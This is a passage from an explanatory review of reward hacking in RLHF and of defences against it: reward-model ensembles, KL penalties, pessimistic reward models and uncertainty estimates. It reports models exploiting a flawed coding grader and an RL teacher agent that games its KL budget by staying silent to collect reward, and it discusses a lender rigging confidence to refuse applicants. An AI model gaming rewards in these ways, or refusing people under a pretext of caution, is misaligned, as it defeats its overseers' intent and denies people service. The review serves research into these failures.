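| Short | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Long | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The long answer wins however large the penalty's multiplier is, because the multiplier applies to zero. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the evaluators share. For example, three scores of 4 are as consistent with a true quality of 4 and no error as with a true quality of 2 and a shared error of 2.

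Adding more reward models does little if their errors are correlated. If J reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 2.0.

Finding an error that all the reward models share requires outside information. One stronger judge isn't enough, because random errors in its ratings look exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and a separate judge.

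Eisenstein and colleagues explain why training leads to answers that a whole ensemble of reward models misjudges. The reward models tend to disagree about close calls, but reinforcement learning can move a language model's answers far from the data the reward models were trained on, where those models can all be wrong in the same way.

### The KL penalty

The usual form of built-in caution is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the KL anchor in abstention training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the review, describes it as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026:

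adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the starting model's. For each possible answer, it multiplies the new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds up the results to give a total in nats. If a model used to write long answers 10% of the time and now does so 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.76 nats.

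The penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, so it still works when all the reward models share an error. In the example above, suppose the starting model writes the long answer 10% of the time. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| λ | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
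| 0.2 | 94% |

The shares would be the same if the long answer really deserved its score of 4. The penalty is the same for a real improvement as for an error, just as conservative Q-learning doesn't measure how well the data support a rare action.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a coding experiment in which a model trained without a safeguard exploited a flaw in the automatic grader 49.8% of the time. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but it also kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so training lost most of its benefit.

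### When extreme errors defeat the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the penalty can fail completely under a condition that depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t is 1/t² under the starting model. A language model could raise its average score by at least 10 if it gave such answers with probability 10/t:

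| Size of the error, t | Chance at the start | Chance after training | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

The average score rises by at least 10 every time, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty, without giving better answers on average. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same increase would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

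Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high quality. The reward models' tendency to overrate length and lists suggests that real errors don't meet these conditions, because they follow a pattern that training can exploit.

The two reward models the researchers tested looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that would get extreme scores from the larger model, which had 7 billion parameters. A language model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model. Complete failure therefore seems unlikely with reward models like these, though future ones could have heavier tails. Capping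 the reward for each answer would also prevent it.

### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

The KL penalty relies on the starting model being safe. For a language model, the starting model is usually an imitation of people, learned from their writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

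Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator trained on limited data gives pressing it a 1% probability. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the person. Even a well-made imitator can have this problem in a new situation, because its data isn't enough to rule the button out.

Cohen and colleagues developed this into a more general argument:

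1. In a new situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take.
2. It gives more of that probability to behavior with a short description, because it prefers simple explanations of what people do.
3. A policy that gets nearly the highest possible reward can have a short description, such as "find whatever maximizes this number".
4. An agent can therefore act normally until something new happens, then switch to that policy at a modest KL cost.

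For an idealized imitator, the KL divergence from switching to pursue a goal after a new event depends on how short a description of the goal and the event can be. The safe limit on KL divergence grows extremely slowly with the amount of training data, because more data rules out only events that have already occurred.

To see whether real models behave similarly, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's starting point. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either had almost no effect or kept the agent from learning much, so the researchers instead strictly limited the total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

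With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the starting model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

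A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a model to adopt a behavior that the starting model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would stay silent after a student wrote something like "I didn't want to bother you." In longer conversations with the same total budget, the model stayed silent at least as often, although the average KL divergence per word was lower. A lasting change in behavior can therefore occur even when the average divergence per word is small.

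The experiment supports the narrow claim that training can turn a rare, simple behavior into a routine one while staying within a fairly strict KL limit. It didn't test whether high-reward policies tend to be simple, and the silent teacher was harmless.

### A remedy that brings uncertainty back

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a pessimistic imitator instead. The system considers every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose there are three plausible models:

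| Action | First model | Second model | Third model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Ask for details | 30% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. It asks more often when the models' predictions differ more, so its rate of asking is an explicit uncertainty estimate inside a KL penalty. An agent with any finite KL budget can never choose silence in this example, because one plausible model gives it zero probability.

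If an accurate model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the person. The imitator also asks for help less often over time.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. An ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible. If every imitator wrongly assigned silence a 5% probability, the lowest probability would also be 5%, so the shared-error problem would remain.

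### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

Developers can also build the caution into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, started with an ordinary reward model and continued training it to minimize

average score of selected answers − average score of reference answers + β × error on human comparisons

The selected answers are those the reward model ranks highest out of 64. Training lowers their scores unless the human comparisons support them, much as conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions that look best. A larger β keeps the reward model closer to the human comparisons. This is built-in pessimism because no step calculates uncertainty.

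They then trained language models to write summaries, using reinforcement learning with each reward model. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the result to a summary written by a person:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
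| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that happened without a KL penalty. The result shows that a model can move far from its starting point and still write good summaries, so a strict KL penalty can be over-cautious. But the pessimistic model's lead over the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points. The lead was larger, 98.3 against 91.8, on a task of completing movie reviews positively, where the researchers knew the true reward. All the trained models had only 1 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works against a more capable one.

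Other recent methods suggest that developers can improve on a KL penalty alone. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes reward models trained on inputs designed to fool them. Language models trained with these reward models drifted less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training toward solutions where the gradient is small, because reward models tended to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments.

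### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An explicit estimate doesn't have to come from disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. As in deep-SPIBB, a larger error indicates a less familiar input, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward. These are the accuracies when the system chose from 512 answers:

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus uncertainty | Lowest uncertainty only |
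|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, but the penalty also helped on the other two tests. This estimate can flag an answer that every reward model overrates, if the answer is unusual. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

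On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward worked best. The most typical answer was the safest choice there, and choosing it resembles staying close to the starting model. Some of the benefit may have come from formatting, because the penalty favored answers that gave their result in the required form, and the long answer hadn't.

Larger networks reproduced the features with about half the error but led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also reproduced the features of unusual answers well.

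Best-of-n is also a mild test, because choosing from 512 answers moves a model by at most about 5.2 nats, whereas Xu's models moved by more than 100 without a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues didn't train a language model against their estimate, so it is unclear whether the estimate would survive that much pressure.

The same gap affects calibrated uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to give a range for each score. Their method gives an answer less influence on training when its range is wide:

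weight = variance of real differences / (variance of real differences + variance from uncertainty)

If the real differences have a variance of 4, an answer whose uncertainty has a variance of 1 gets a weight of 0.8, and one whose uncertainty has a variance of 36 gets a weight of 0.1. In tests on three sets of existing answers, the ranges identified reliable scores better than every alternative Pan and colleagues tried. But the researchers set the ranges using data similar to the reward model's training data. They acknowledge that the ranges may become less reliable as training changes the language model's answers, and they leave broader tests of this to future work.

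### Combining the two kinds of caution

The two kinds of caution fail in different cases, so it makes sense to combine them. Coste and colleagues found that an ensemble with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented over-optimization in reinforcement learning without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, at 0.2, and performance fell significantly. The ensemble handled errors specific to individual reward models, so the KL penalty could be weak enough to allow useful changes.

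This is the best direct evidence for a combination, but the language model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and another reward model stood in for the true reward. Eisenstein's ensembles were also used with a KL penalty, and errors shared by the ensemble members still changed the language models' behavior.

Recent theory treats pessimism and uncertainty estimates as parts of one objective. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution. It uses this distribution to derive an adjusted reward that developers can use in ordinary training with a KL penalty. The adjustment can only be as good as the distribution. If the distribution came from an ensemble whose members agreed because they shared an error, it would miss that error.

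In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that more built-in caution led to more damage from over-optimization in later training. They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on human preferences, with a different strength of constraint keeping each one close to its starting model. They then trained each version further on math problems, using an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of total damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the constraint got stronger.

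They suggest that a more cautious model writes less varied answers and so has fewer ways to make real improvements. Their measurements don't support this well. The three versions had almost the same variety in their word choices before the further training, and the most cautious one became slightly more varied during it. The learned score also mostly rose less than true accuracy, which is the opposite of over-optimization. The result comes from only three settings, so it justifies more tests but doesn't justify avoiding early caution.

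### Deliberate manipulation

People can also deliberately manipulate confidence estimates or trigger needless refusals. Even a system's operator may have a motive to do so. A lender, for example, could make its model appear uncertain about certain applicants, then refuse to serve them and present the refusal as caution.

Rabanser and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, propose a two-part audit. An auditor first checks the model's calibration on a set of reference cases. If the model reports 55% confidence on a group of cases but gets 95% of them right, someone may have lowered its confidence artificially. The operator must also supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that the reported confidence came from the model in use without revealing the model. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports that the audit effectively prevented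 this abuse in tests.

The audit can detect lowered confidence only in the kinds of cases that the reference set covers. It also requires a confidence figure, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that an operator has trained to refuse certain people without calculating one.
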